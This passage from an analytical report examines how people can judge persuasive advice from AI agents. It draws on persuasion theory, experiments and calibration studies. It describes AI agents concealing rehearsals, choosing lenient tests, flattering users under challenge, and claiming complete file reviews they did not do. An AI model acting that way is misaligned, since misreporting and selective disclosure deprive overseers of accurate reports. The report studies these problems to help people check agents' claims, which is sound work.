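Milgrom's proof is shorter. The salesman can always show the full data, so he will never make a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would. This means the buyer never underestimates the product. A buyer who reasons correctly also can't overestimate it on average, and any overestimate would raise the average because there are no underestimates to offset it. The buyer's estimate must therefore be right every time, so the report must convey everything that matters to the purchase.

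Milgrom points out that this result depends on a strong assumption. The buyer must be able to detect concealment, which amounts to verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know." If the judge can't tell whether the agent ran ten rehearsals or only the seven it mentions, the judge can't infer anything from its silence about the other three.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. This is close to the ten-draft problem, except that Milgrom's buyer knows how many observations exist. A judge who doesn't know how many drafts the agent wrote should settle on 77.4%, a figure that is wrong for both one draft and ten, if the two seem equally likely.

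Full disclosure would make a large difference. Suppose the agent had to show all ten drafts, and the judge found *k* of them convincing. The likelihood ratio would be

3^*k* × (1/2)^(10 − *k*).

If the plan would work, about six of the ten drafts should convince the judge, which would raise the judge's belief to 99.1%. If it would fail, about two should, and belief would fall to 7.6%. When the agent chose which draft to show, the same ten drafts supported a belief of only 72.3%. The drafts would have to be independent, which is hard to achieve with one model, but the comparison shows how much information can be lost when the agent chooses what the judge sees.

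### Choosing what to investigate

Even an advocate that reports every result honestly can steer a rational judge if it chooses what to investigate. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor who decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness, but must by law report the full outcome. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants the correct verdict. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, so without more evidence the judge acquits.

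A perfect investigation would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a flawed one that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of those 60 are guilty, so the trial judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that an indifferent judge convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

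The trial judge makes no error in any of this. An unfavourable result doesn't hurt the prosecutor, because the trial judge would have acquitted anyway. A favourable result only has to raise the probability of guilt to 50%, since the judge will convict at that point and stronger evidence would add nothing. So the prosecutor can use an investigation that also incriminates some innocent people.

The migration has the same structure. At a 70% base rate of success, the company refuses by default and approves only if the evidence raises the chance of success to 93.75%. Suppose the agent designs a rehearsal that every workable migration passes, along with 7 in 45 unworkable ones. This rehearsal sounds rigorous because it catches 84% of the plans that would fail, but a pass raises the chance of success to exactly the 93.75% needed for approval.

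Of 1,000 plans, the company would approve about 747. The 700 that succeed would save it $280 million, and the 47 or so that fail would cost it the same amount. With a perfect rehearsal, it would have kept the full $280 million, or $280,000 per plan considered. By choosing a slightly lenient test, the agent gets only about 47 more plans in 1,000 approved, but their failures cancel the entire benefit of testing.

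Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't hide or distort a result once it is known, and that the receiver knows how the investigation works. Many judges of AI advice are in a worse position. An agent that runs several rehearsals and reports only one violates the first assumption, and a memo that mentions "a successful rehearsal" without describing it violates the second. A judge should at least ask how likely the rehearsal was to succeed even if the migration was going to fail.

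In this model, where the sender designs the investigation, bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can reduce how much information passes between them, unlike in cheap talk. A company therefore can't assume that an agent whose aims are closer to its own will choose more revealing tests.

### Arguments the judge can't check

These models assume a judge who can work out what each message implies. Most people facing a clever argument in an unfamiliar field can't do that, and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that they are often right not to try. In his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2019, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos* and finding it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which convinced him of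 Velikovsky's view again.

Alexander stopped trusting Velikovsky's arguments after reading other cranks, several of whom argued just as well for theories that contradicted one another. They explained Noah's Flood, for example, as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor strike. Most of the theories had to be false, yet all of them had seemed practically proven, so Alexander concluded that his own sense of being convinced was worthless in ancient history. He decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe.

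In this report's terms, he had found that his likelihood ratio in that field was close to 1. He too concludes that if false arguments are as convincing as true ones, the right response is to ignore them and keep the prior belief. He calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness, and thinks most people need it because politicians, dishonest businessmen and smooth-talking partners could otherwise argue them into anything. He also defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies, because many of these studies are wrong and it is safer to wait for repeated trials and for institutions to sift the results.

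Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most cases, except when he meets notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He suspects that very clever people can safely take arguments seriously because bad ones have rarely fooled them. By that reasoning, a judge's general intelligence matters less than how well the judge knows the subject and how skilled the advocate is. An experienced manager may be right to trust their impression of a colleague's memo but wrong to trust the same impression of a memo by an AI agent that knows far more than they do about databases.

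In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), also on Slate Star Codex, Alexander calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon because, under ideal conditions, the side that is right can present stronger evidence. He calls rhetoric, documentaries and violence symmetric because they work equally well for anyone. Health officials can make a moving film about a smoker who died of cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If both hire good film-makers, viewers will learn little from the films about whether smoking is dangerous.

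A symmetric method has a likelihood ratio of 1, and an asymmetric one has a ratio above 1. The judge needs a method that favours true claims. Alexander describes the asymmetry as favouring "the good guys", but well-meaning people can be wrong about a fact. He also admits that the ideal conditions may never occur. For a productive debate, he requires at least that two people with opposing views actually talk to each other, both want to be there, each accepts the other might be right, nobody is under pressure to score points, and they stick to the subject. An agent that sends message after message without waiting for a reply and demands a commitment that night fails several of these standards.

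The form of an argument can't guarantee the asymmetry either. A language model can write numbered premises and a tidy conclusion for almost any plan. If the judge doesn't test the premises, the logical layout is only rhetoric, and it may work better than other rhetoric on readers who pride themselves on following arguments.

In one of Alexander's examples, two teams of researchers had reached opposite results on whether correcting people's false beliefs makes them hold those beliefs more strongly. They ran a larger study together, with all four researchers contributing to the method and checking the results independently, and found that corrections mostly don't backfire. This worked better because neither side had the prosecutor's advantage of being able to choose a test that suited it.

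### True surprises

A judge who ignores every argument that can't be trusted will miss some true and important conclusions. Alexander accepts this and writes that people who lack epistemic learned helplessness are more likely to believe Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong and get others to consider it.

For routine plans, ignoring every argument costs much less than believing every argument. A judge who ignores them all stays at 70% and refuses every migration, which gives up $280,000 per plan compared with a judge who could tell good plans from bad ones perfectly. A judge who believes them all approves every plan and loses $1.52 million per plan.

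Surprising claims are a harder case because the judge's starting belief may be badly wrong. Suppose the agent reports that the old database has been silently corrupting customer records for months, and the company's engineers put the chance of this at 1%. If the agent is right, doing nothing is no longer safe, because every week of delay damages more records.

If a convincing memo from the agent has a likelihood ratio of 3, it raises a 1% probability to only 2.9%, so a judge who weighs it correctly will do nearly the same as one who ignores it.

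An engineer could instead check the claim by picking a set of records and comparing them with an old backup. Suppose this would reveal unexplained differences with probability 0.98 if the agent is right and 0.02 if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 49, so finding differences raises the probability that the agent is right from 1% to 33%. If a second, independent check of the same quality also finds differences, the probability rises to 96%. The distrustful judge can reach this conclusion without finding the memo convincing.

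Checks like these still work against a skilled advocate because rewriting the memo can't change what the backup contains. The agent's argument is still useful, since without it nobody would have thought to look. A judge can therefore use an argument to decide what to check, give little weight to how persuasive it is, and base their belief on what the checks find. This works only for steps that someone can verify without relying on the agent's account of them.

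It also matters who chooses the checks. Suppose the agent runs ten independent comparisons of this kind and tells the engineer to repeat only the one that showed differences. If the database is sound, the chance that at least one comparison shows differences is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 49 to about 5.5, and the probability of corruption rises only to about 5%, even though the engineer has confirmed the differences and the agent has reported nothing false. The judge can avoid this by having the engineer choose which records to compare, or by asking for the results of all ten comparisons.

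## How well people spot confident AI advice that is wrong

A memo's persuasiveness is evidence that its advice is right only if right advice convinces people more often than wrong advice does. Researchers have tested this by having AI systems argue for answers that the researchers knew were right or wrong. Participants often followed the wrong advice, and doing so made them more confident.

The experiments don't show how often AI advice is wrong in everyday use. In several of them, the researchers told the model to argue for a false answer or chose questions it usually gets wrong, because they wanted to see how people respond to bad advice.

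### An adviser with a track record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which people discussed quiz questions with an adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half right, as they would by guessing. They then discussed five of these with a language model and answered them again. In the first experiment, the conversations averaged just over a minute.

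The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. Depending on the participant's group, the model argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

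| Experiment | Final question | Feedback | Switched, if model had been right | Switched, if half right | Switched, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One they felt unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One they felt unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | The right answer they felt surest of | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | The right answer they felt surest of | No | 38% | – | 48% |
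| 4 | One they felt sure about | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

When people got feedback, they relied less on a model that had been wrong. Without feedback, there was no detectable difference in persuasiveness between a model that had been wrong four times in a row and one that had been right four times. The gap between 48% and 38% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance.

In the third experiment, the model's last answer was always wrong. Among people whose adviser had been right every time before that, 67% gave up a correct answer on its advice. They had learned from feedback that the adviser was reliable. A manager whose agent has completed twenty migrations could make the same mistake on the twenty-first.

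Participants also became more confident without becoming more accurate. In the first experiment, their average confidence on the final question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

In the first experiment, people who had dealt with the always-wrong model rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them accepted its last answer. They also couldn't tell why it was wrong. They rated "it made errors" and "someone instructed it to argue for a wrong answer" as about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, although the second was correct. Someone who catches an AI system in several errors may therefore still not know whether it is careless or deceptive.

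The first three experiments used students at one American university, and nobody earned anything for a correct answer. A manager with $6 million at stake would presumably try harder. Each experiment used only one model, GPT-4.5 in the first three and GPT-5 in the fourth.

### When true claims persuade more

Jones and colleagues measured the truth advantage, or how much more persuasive models are when they are right, by pooling the first and last conversations from their experiments. They left out conversations in which the model's record could distort the comparison. When a model disagreed with a participant, it changed their mind 81% of the time if it argued for the right answer and 71% of the time if it argued for the wrong one.

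Participants who had been surer of their own answer were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the researchers' statistical model, people who were 50% confident switched to a right answer 83% of the time and to a wrong one 82% of the time. For people who were 90% confident, the rates were 77% and 60%. Those who felt unsure apparently had little knowledge to check the argument against.

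These rates give likelihood ratios of 1.01 for an unsure judge and 1.28 for a confident one. Suppose that 70% of the plans that the head of operations initially opposes would in fact work. If the agent wins over an unsure head of operations, the chance that the plan will work is still about 70%. If it wins over a confident one, the chance rises to 75%, well short of the 93.75% that the migration needs. The chance shifts more, to 57%, if a confident one remains unconvinced, because the ratio is then 0.23/0.40. Quiz questions are a rough guide to database migrations, but correct advice would need a much larger persuasive advantage over wrong advice to justify approval.

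In the fourth experiment, some participants discussed the questions with another person instead of GPT-5. Across all five conversations, participants agreed with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. On the last question, human advisers persuaded participants 65% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33% when arguing for the wrong one, a likelihood ratio of about 2. GPT-5's rates were 78% and 63%, a ratio of 1.2, and that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

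Human advisers did worst when they had to argue for a false answer they had rejected, succeeding only 26% of the time. People may find it hard to make a good case for something they don't believe. If models don't have this difficulty, managers used to colleagues who bluff badly will be poorly prepared for an AI agent. But the experiment doesn't establish that models differ from people here, because the advantage of arguing for the true answer did not differ significantly between people and GPT-5.

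### Conspiracy theories and an instruction to be accurate

A larger set of experiments found that AI was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt uncertain about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories in the first three studies as false, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

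| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

For the first two versions of GPT-4o, the effects in the two directions did not differ significantly. Results for the later models varied and did not consistently favour the truth. This fits the quiz results, because the participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, and Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage among unsure people.

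Instructing GPT-4o to persuade people using only truthful arguments cut its power to promote the theories by roughly two-thirds but left its power to debunk them about the same. Of the checkable claims it made in favour of the theories, 6% were false, compared with 23% for the standard model. In about 15% of the conversations where it should have promoted a theory, it failed to do so, and often began to argue against the theory as it set out the facts. Even when it did promote the theory, it was only 64% as effective as the standard model.

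GPT-5.2 behaved like this without the instruction. When the researchers asked it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in most conversations, and belief in it fell by 14 points.

The judge can ask for accuracy in one sentence, so the instruction seems worth including. But it can only help to the extent that the model can detect its own false claims. The agent that never discovered the billing program would follow the instruction and still write 95%.

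True statements can also mislead. Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of conversations in which the model's claims for a theory were most accurate on average. Those conversations still raised belief in the theory by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two studies, and by 5.1 points under the accuracy instruction. The model had selected suggestive facts and left out their context.

### Losing "I don't know"

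Someone judging an argument can accept it, reject it, or say there isn't enough evidence to decide. For the head of operations, the third option means leaving the database where it is. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to choose that option.

In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could leave any question unanswered. The researchers chose these questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. The newer models tested answered most of them correctly, but all failed on the hardest.

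In the first experiment, people without access to AI advice declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people with access. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. When no money was at stake, people without AI advice got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2% right, so some participants must have given up answers they would have got right on their own. In the one experiment that measured confidence, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI advice and 76 with it.

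In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by saying "I don't know", so an answer was worth giving only if it had a better than even chance of being right. When the researchers repeated this rule at every question, people asked for AI advice less often and ignored it more. But they still said "I don't know" only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people who had the same incentive and no AI advice. Those with advice were right 16% of the time and wrong 76%, so they lost an average of 6 cents a question, while those without it lost about half a cent.

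Whether people had asked for the advice made little difference. When it appeared automatically, with the same payments, the share who declined to answer fell from 39% to 7%. An unrequested memo from an agent might therefore affect a manager too. However, the payments were small, the subject was trivial and the advice was almost always wrong. If an adviser is usually right, answering more often could be sensible.

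In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 participants adapted questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which are designed to suggest a wrong answer that feels obvious. Participants could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions made it right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with having no chatbot, and a faulty one lowered it by 15. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had misled them. Shaw and Nave call people's tendency to adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

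In the experiment with 359 participants, people who consulted the chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its faulty advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's report on the paper. They were therefore only 1.16 times as likely to follow correct advice as faulty advice. Even this ratio may overstate how well they judged the advice, since some who "followed" a correct answer would have reached it without the chatbot.

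### Arguing back

Someone who doubts an AI agent's plan might press the agent to defend it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by Kate Kellogg of MIT, Steven Randazzo and colleagues, in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Many of the 4,339 prompts the researchers logged questioned the model's suggestions.

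The model answered the first challenges with more statistics supporting its original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion. After further challenges, it combined claims about its own credibility with logical arguments and friendly language. It might admit an error but call it minor, or blame the consultant for not providing the data.

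A model with a correct answer should be able to give more evidence when challenged, so doing so is not suspicious in itself. Flattery and reassurance, however, have no bearing on which brand is the better investment. Walsh describes the model's tactics but not how many consultants gave in to them, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

Flattery may help a model persuade people, though. Jones and colleagues found that when a model flattered the participant in its first message, the odds that it would persuade them were about two and a half times as high. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may partly have been a response to people who were already friendly. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations and GPT-4.5 did so in 40%.

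Challenging the model sometimes brought out the truth. The models in these experiments had instructions to hold their position, but they openly abandoned it in 8% of conversations where they were arguing for a wrong answer, compared with only one of 1,467 where they were arguing for a right one. Models conceded more often if the participant had disagreed from the start. Nearly half of all concessions came from one puzzle, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The model had to claim that the starter would reach half its tenth-day size on day five. The right answer is day nine, since the starter doubles between then and day ten.

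A concession under such instructions is therefore strong evidence that the claim was false. The lack of a concession is very weak evidence that the claim was true, because models arguing for wrong answers did not concede 92% of the time, and GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. In ordinary use, a concession is harder to interpret, because a sycophantic model may abandon a correct answer to agree with the user.

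### The case that people are not gullible

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier takes a more favourable view of human judgment, arguing that people are not gullible and give more weight to strong arguments than weak ones. If so, people should usually end up believing true claims, because more and better evidence supports them. Jones and colleagues cite his 2020 work for the hope that people who hear a variety of views will tend towards the truth.

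Several results fit this view. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a statement of which answer was correct, with no reasons. On the last question, 17% of them switched answers, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation, so participants did not simply obey the machine. Conversation also gave true claims an advantage over false ones. In the first four conversations of that experiment, without feedback, models that disagreed with a participant won them over 81% of the time when the model was right and 48% when it was wrong. With the bare statement, the rates were 25% and 32%.

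Costello and colleagues found further signs of good judgment. In their first study, 16% of people who heard arguments against a conspiracy theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. When the researchers told misled participants that they had been misled and had a model correct its false claims, belief fell below its starting level. People were also careful about what they would post publicly, as the share who said they would post in a theory's favour fell by 24 percentage points after they heard it debunked, but rose by no more than 9 points after they heard arguments for it, whichever model made them.

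Participants in the first study rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5), which is a problem for Mercier's view. They may well have preferred strong arguments to weak ones, but an argument built on invented facts looks strong to anyone who can't tell that the facts are invented, and few people can check facts in the middle of a conversation. Likewise, a head of operations can judge whether a memo would justify the migration if its claims were true, but can't tell from careful reading whether the rehearsals it mentions took place.

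People are therefore probably less gullible than the worst figures suggest, but not in a way that protects a judge who knows much less than the advocate.

### What helped people tell the difference

Timely feedback helped most clearly in the quiz experiments, because people trusted the models from the start. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, and people relied on it less only after seeing it fail. Without feedback, even people who had resisted a model's false claims did not become more sceptical of it.

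Feedback helped less in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. People learned the result of each question and earned money for right answers, but they still did worse when the chatbot was faulty. A likely reason is that the chatbot was right on some questions and wrong on others. People can learn from feedback how often such an adviser is wrong, but not whether it is wrong this time. For the migration, the decisive feedback comes on Monday, after the decision.

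Confidently knowing the right answer also protected people, but confidence alone is a poor guide to knowledge. Jones and colleagues found that 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as experts in a subject were not. Shaw and Nave also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking deferred less to the chatbot. A manager's years in the job may therefore matter less than whether they work through the plan themselves.

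*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test an AI health assistant, which then gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

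Some participants saw an icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to verify it before continuing, some could click if they wanted to, and some had no way to check. Trust fell only among people who clicked, so the icon alone did not lower it. When clicking was optional, nearly half did it. They may already have been more suspicious, so the group required to click is a useful comparison. But every participant received false information, so the experiment can't show whether checking would have preserved people's trust in a correct answer.

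Checking also changed opinions at Anthropic. According to its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, staff claimed early on that the model had made major research contributions, but these turned out to be smaller when the company followed up. Even people who work on AI for a living had overestimated what the model had done, perhaps as much because they were excited about a new model as because of anything it wrote. The company could correct them because it had finished work to examine, whereas the head of operations has to judge a migration that hasn't happened yet.

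## Checking stated confidence against a track record

A judge can test an agent's stated confidence by looking up how often it was right the last forty times it was 95% sure. Nobody can reliably tell from a single memo whether a plan has a 95% or a 90% chance of success. The check needs earlier claims with stated probabilities, outcomes that someone can verify, and enough of both to rule out luck.

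### Forty earlier claims

Suppose the head of operations searches a year of the agent's messages and lists every claim that came with a probability and now has a known outcome, such as "this fix will pass its tests, 95%". They then group the claims by stated probability. Of the 40 claims made at 95%, 34 came true, or 85%.

A calibrated agent could have had bad luck. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of coming true, the probability of exactly *k* failures among the 40 would be

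C(40, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(40 − *k*),

where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* claims fail. Such an agent should expect two failures, and this one had six. Adding up the probabilities for six or more failures gives about 1.4%, so bad luck is a possible explanation but a poor one.

A shorter record is much weaker evidence. If 17 of 20 claims had come true, the success rate would again be 85%, but a calibrated agent does at least that badly 7.5% of the time. A company that checked a dozen calibrated agents this way should expect about one to have a record that poor.

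The simplest correction is to read the new 95% as 85%. The migration is then worth 6.4 × 0.85 − 6 = −0.56, an average loss of $560,000, so the company should refuse it.

That correction relies only on a small sample. A judge who already had some trust in the agent can count that trust as extra data, for instance as 20 more claims of which 19 came true. The corrected figure is then 53 out of 60, or 88.3%, and the plan loses $347,000 on average. The same method applied to the shorter record gives 36 out of 40, or 90%, which is also below the break-even probability of 93.75%. Twenty outcomes are weak evidence of whether the agent is overconfident, but its stated confidence was only 1.25 points above break-even, so even a mild suspicion of overconfidence is enough to reject the plan.

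A few dozen outcomes can expose a badly inflated 95%, but it takes far more to confirm that the agent's 95% clears the bar for this migration. Even if exactly 95% of the agent's claims had come true, the company would need about 1,200 of them to shrink the usual margin of error (two standard errors) to 1.25 points. Hardly any company will collect that many.

Someone other than the agent should also decide which claims came true. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested twelve models as coding agents that had to review a set of files, and found that they left some files unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agents misled the user, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the gap. An agent that judges its own past claims may overstate its track record just as it may overstate the case in its memos.

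Refused plans are harder to account for, because nobody learns whether they would have worked. If the company approved only the proposals that its engineers also liked, the record reflects the combined judgment of the agent and the engineers, and the agent's judgment alone may be worse.

### Calibration without information

An agent can be perfectly calibrated and no use to anyone. To see how, it helps to have a score that covers a whole record. The usual one is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't:

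BS = (1/N) Σ (*p* − *y*)².

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The agent's 40 claims score (34 × 0.05² + 6 × 0.95²)/40 = 0.1375. If it had said 85% each time, it would have scored 0.1275.

The score rewards honesty. If a claim's true chance is *q* and the agent states *c*, the expected squared error is

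*q*(1 − *q*) + (*c* − *q*)².

The agent can't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when the agent states the true chance. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses this property to train agents by rewarding them for low Brier scores.

For a whole record, the score splits into three parts. Let group *k* contain *n* claims made at probability *c*, of which a share *o* came true, and let *b* be the share of all N claims that came true. Then, summing over the groups,

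BS = (1/N) Σ *n*(*c* − *o*)² − (1/N) Σ *n*(*o* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

The first part is calibration error, the gap between the agent's stated confidence and what happened. The second is resolution, how far the success rates of the groups differ from the overall rate. Higher resolution counts in the agent's favour, so this part is subtracted. The last part is base uncertainty, which depends only on how mixed the outcomes were and is the same for every forecaster given the same cases.

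Suppose four agents each assess the same 100 migrations, of which 70 succeed. Two of the agents can sort the migrations into a good half, where 49 of 50 succeed, and a poor half, where 21 of 50 succeed. Base uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all four agents.

| What the agent states | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every plan | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 95% for every plan | 0.063 | 0 | 0.273 |
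| 98% for the good half, 42% for the poor half | 0 | 0.078 | 0.132 |
| 99% for the good half, 80% for the poor half | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.204 |

The agent that always states the base rate has no calibration error, but the company would do equally well without it, knowing only that the base rate is 70%. Either way, the company would refuse every plan. The calibrated agent that can sort plans lets the company approve the good half, which is worth $136,000 per plan considered.

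The agent in the bottom row has almost the same Brier score as the one that always says 70%. But its 99% is above the break-even and its 80% is below, so the company would make exactly the right approvals by believing it. For plans with other stakes, the company could use the record to correct the agent's figures. No correction could help with the agent that says 95% every time, because its answers don't distinguish between plans. A single Brier score doesn't always reveal this difference. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) makes the related point that a good Brier score doesn't show whether the probabilities can be taken at face value, and reports calibration separately.

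### How well models judge their own chances

Models' overconfidence depends on how hard the task is. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen et al., 2025) tested three models from 2024 on multiple-choice science questions at high school, college and expert level. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern, but the models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's does. When GPT-4o gave its answer and confidence together, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 points in college biology, where it got 96% right, and 43 points in expert physics, where it got 43% right.

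Asking for the estimate separately, before any answer, halved the gap in expert physics to 21 points. But with Claude 3 Sonnet, the same method widened the gap in college biology from 4 points to 17. The model answered about 89% of those questions correctly, so the wider gap must be mostly underconfidence. Lowering a model's stated confidence on every subject reduces overconfidence, but it worsens calibration on subjects where the model wasn't overconfident.

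Those models are old, and an answer to a question is easier to assess than a long piece of work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied tasks more like the migration. They had three coding agents attempt 100 software tasks that typically required changes to several files, then asked a second agent built on the same model for the probability that the finished work was correct. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

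| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The low AUROC scores are a more serious problem for the judge than the inflated estimates. When the researchers applied a standard statistical correction to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates, the average calibration gap fell to about one point. But this kind of correction doesn't change the order of the estimates, so successes and failures remained nearly as hard to tell apart. After correction, the model performs much like the agent that always states the base rate.

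Agents' growing doubt was no more informative than their confidence. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for confidence estimates during the work, confidence fell between the first and last checks on 97% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.5 and 71% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed.

Newer models have the same fault. *AgentTime* (2026) asked coding agents to predict their scores on hidden tests of programs they had just written. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 percentage points on average, and their predictions had little relation to the results. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted scores in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50%. On one especially hard program, two models recognised that the work had gone badly but still predicted around 70%; the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

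Other studies have found models' stated confidence more informative. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that agents' confidence is useful for ranking cases but needs correcting before it can be used as a probability. It attributes this to an agent's incentive to justify an action it has already committed to. The tasks may explain the difference from Kaddour and colleagues' results, since short exercises vary more obviously in difficulty than large changes to real software, but nobody seems to have tested this.

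Barkan and colleagues also tested how models act on their estimates. They offered each model a series of nine contracts that paid $1 if it solved a task and cost $1 if it failed, with tasks chosen so that the model could solve half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high, so the models accepted contracts they should have declined. The migration agent may have the same problem. Given its 95% estimate, its recommendation follows from the payoffs, and a judge who checks only that step will find no mistake.

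Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 accepted fewer contracts as their failures accumulated and earned more, while other models, including GPT-4.1, barely changed. No model lowered its predicted success rate to 50%, even when shown its own failures. It is therefore worth showing the agent its record of 34 out of 40 and asking for a new estimate, but the judge should still correct that estimate.

Training can help more. Hathidara trained a small model on text-based household tasks and rewarded it at each step for confidence that matched how the whole attempt turned out. Its average calibration gap fell from 42 points to below 12. The trained model's confidence indicated from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much less useful for telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The confidence of a similar agent at the company would indicate that database migrations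 are hard for it, but little about whether this weekend's will work.

#### Forecasts that are too cautious

AI forecasts are usually overconfident when they err, but some are underconfident. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes cases from the same FutureSearch audit that found an 8% forecast for a successful UN resolution. In one, the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had to forecast whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. It noted that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters, which gives 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and forecast a 25% chance. More than 2 million people voted.

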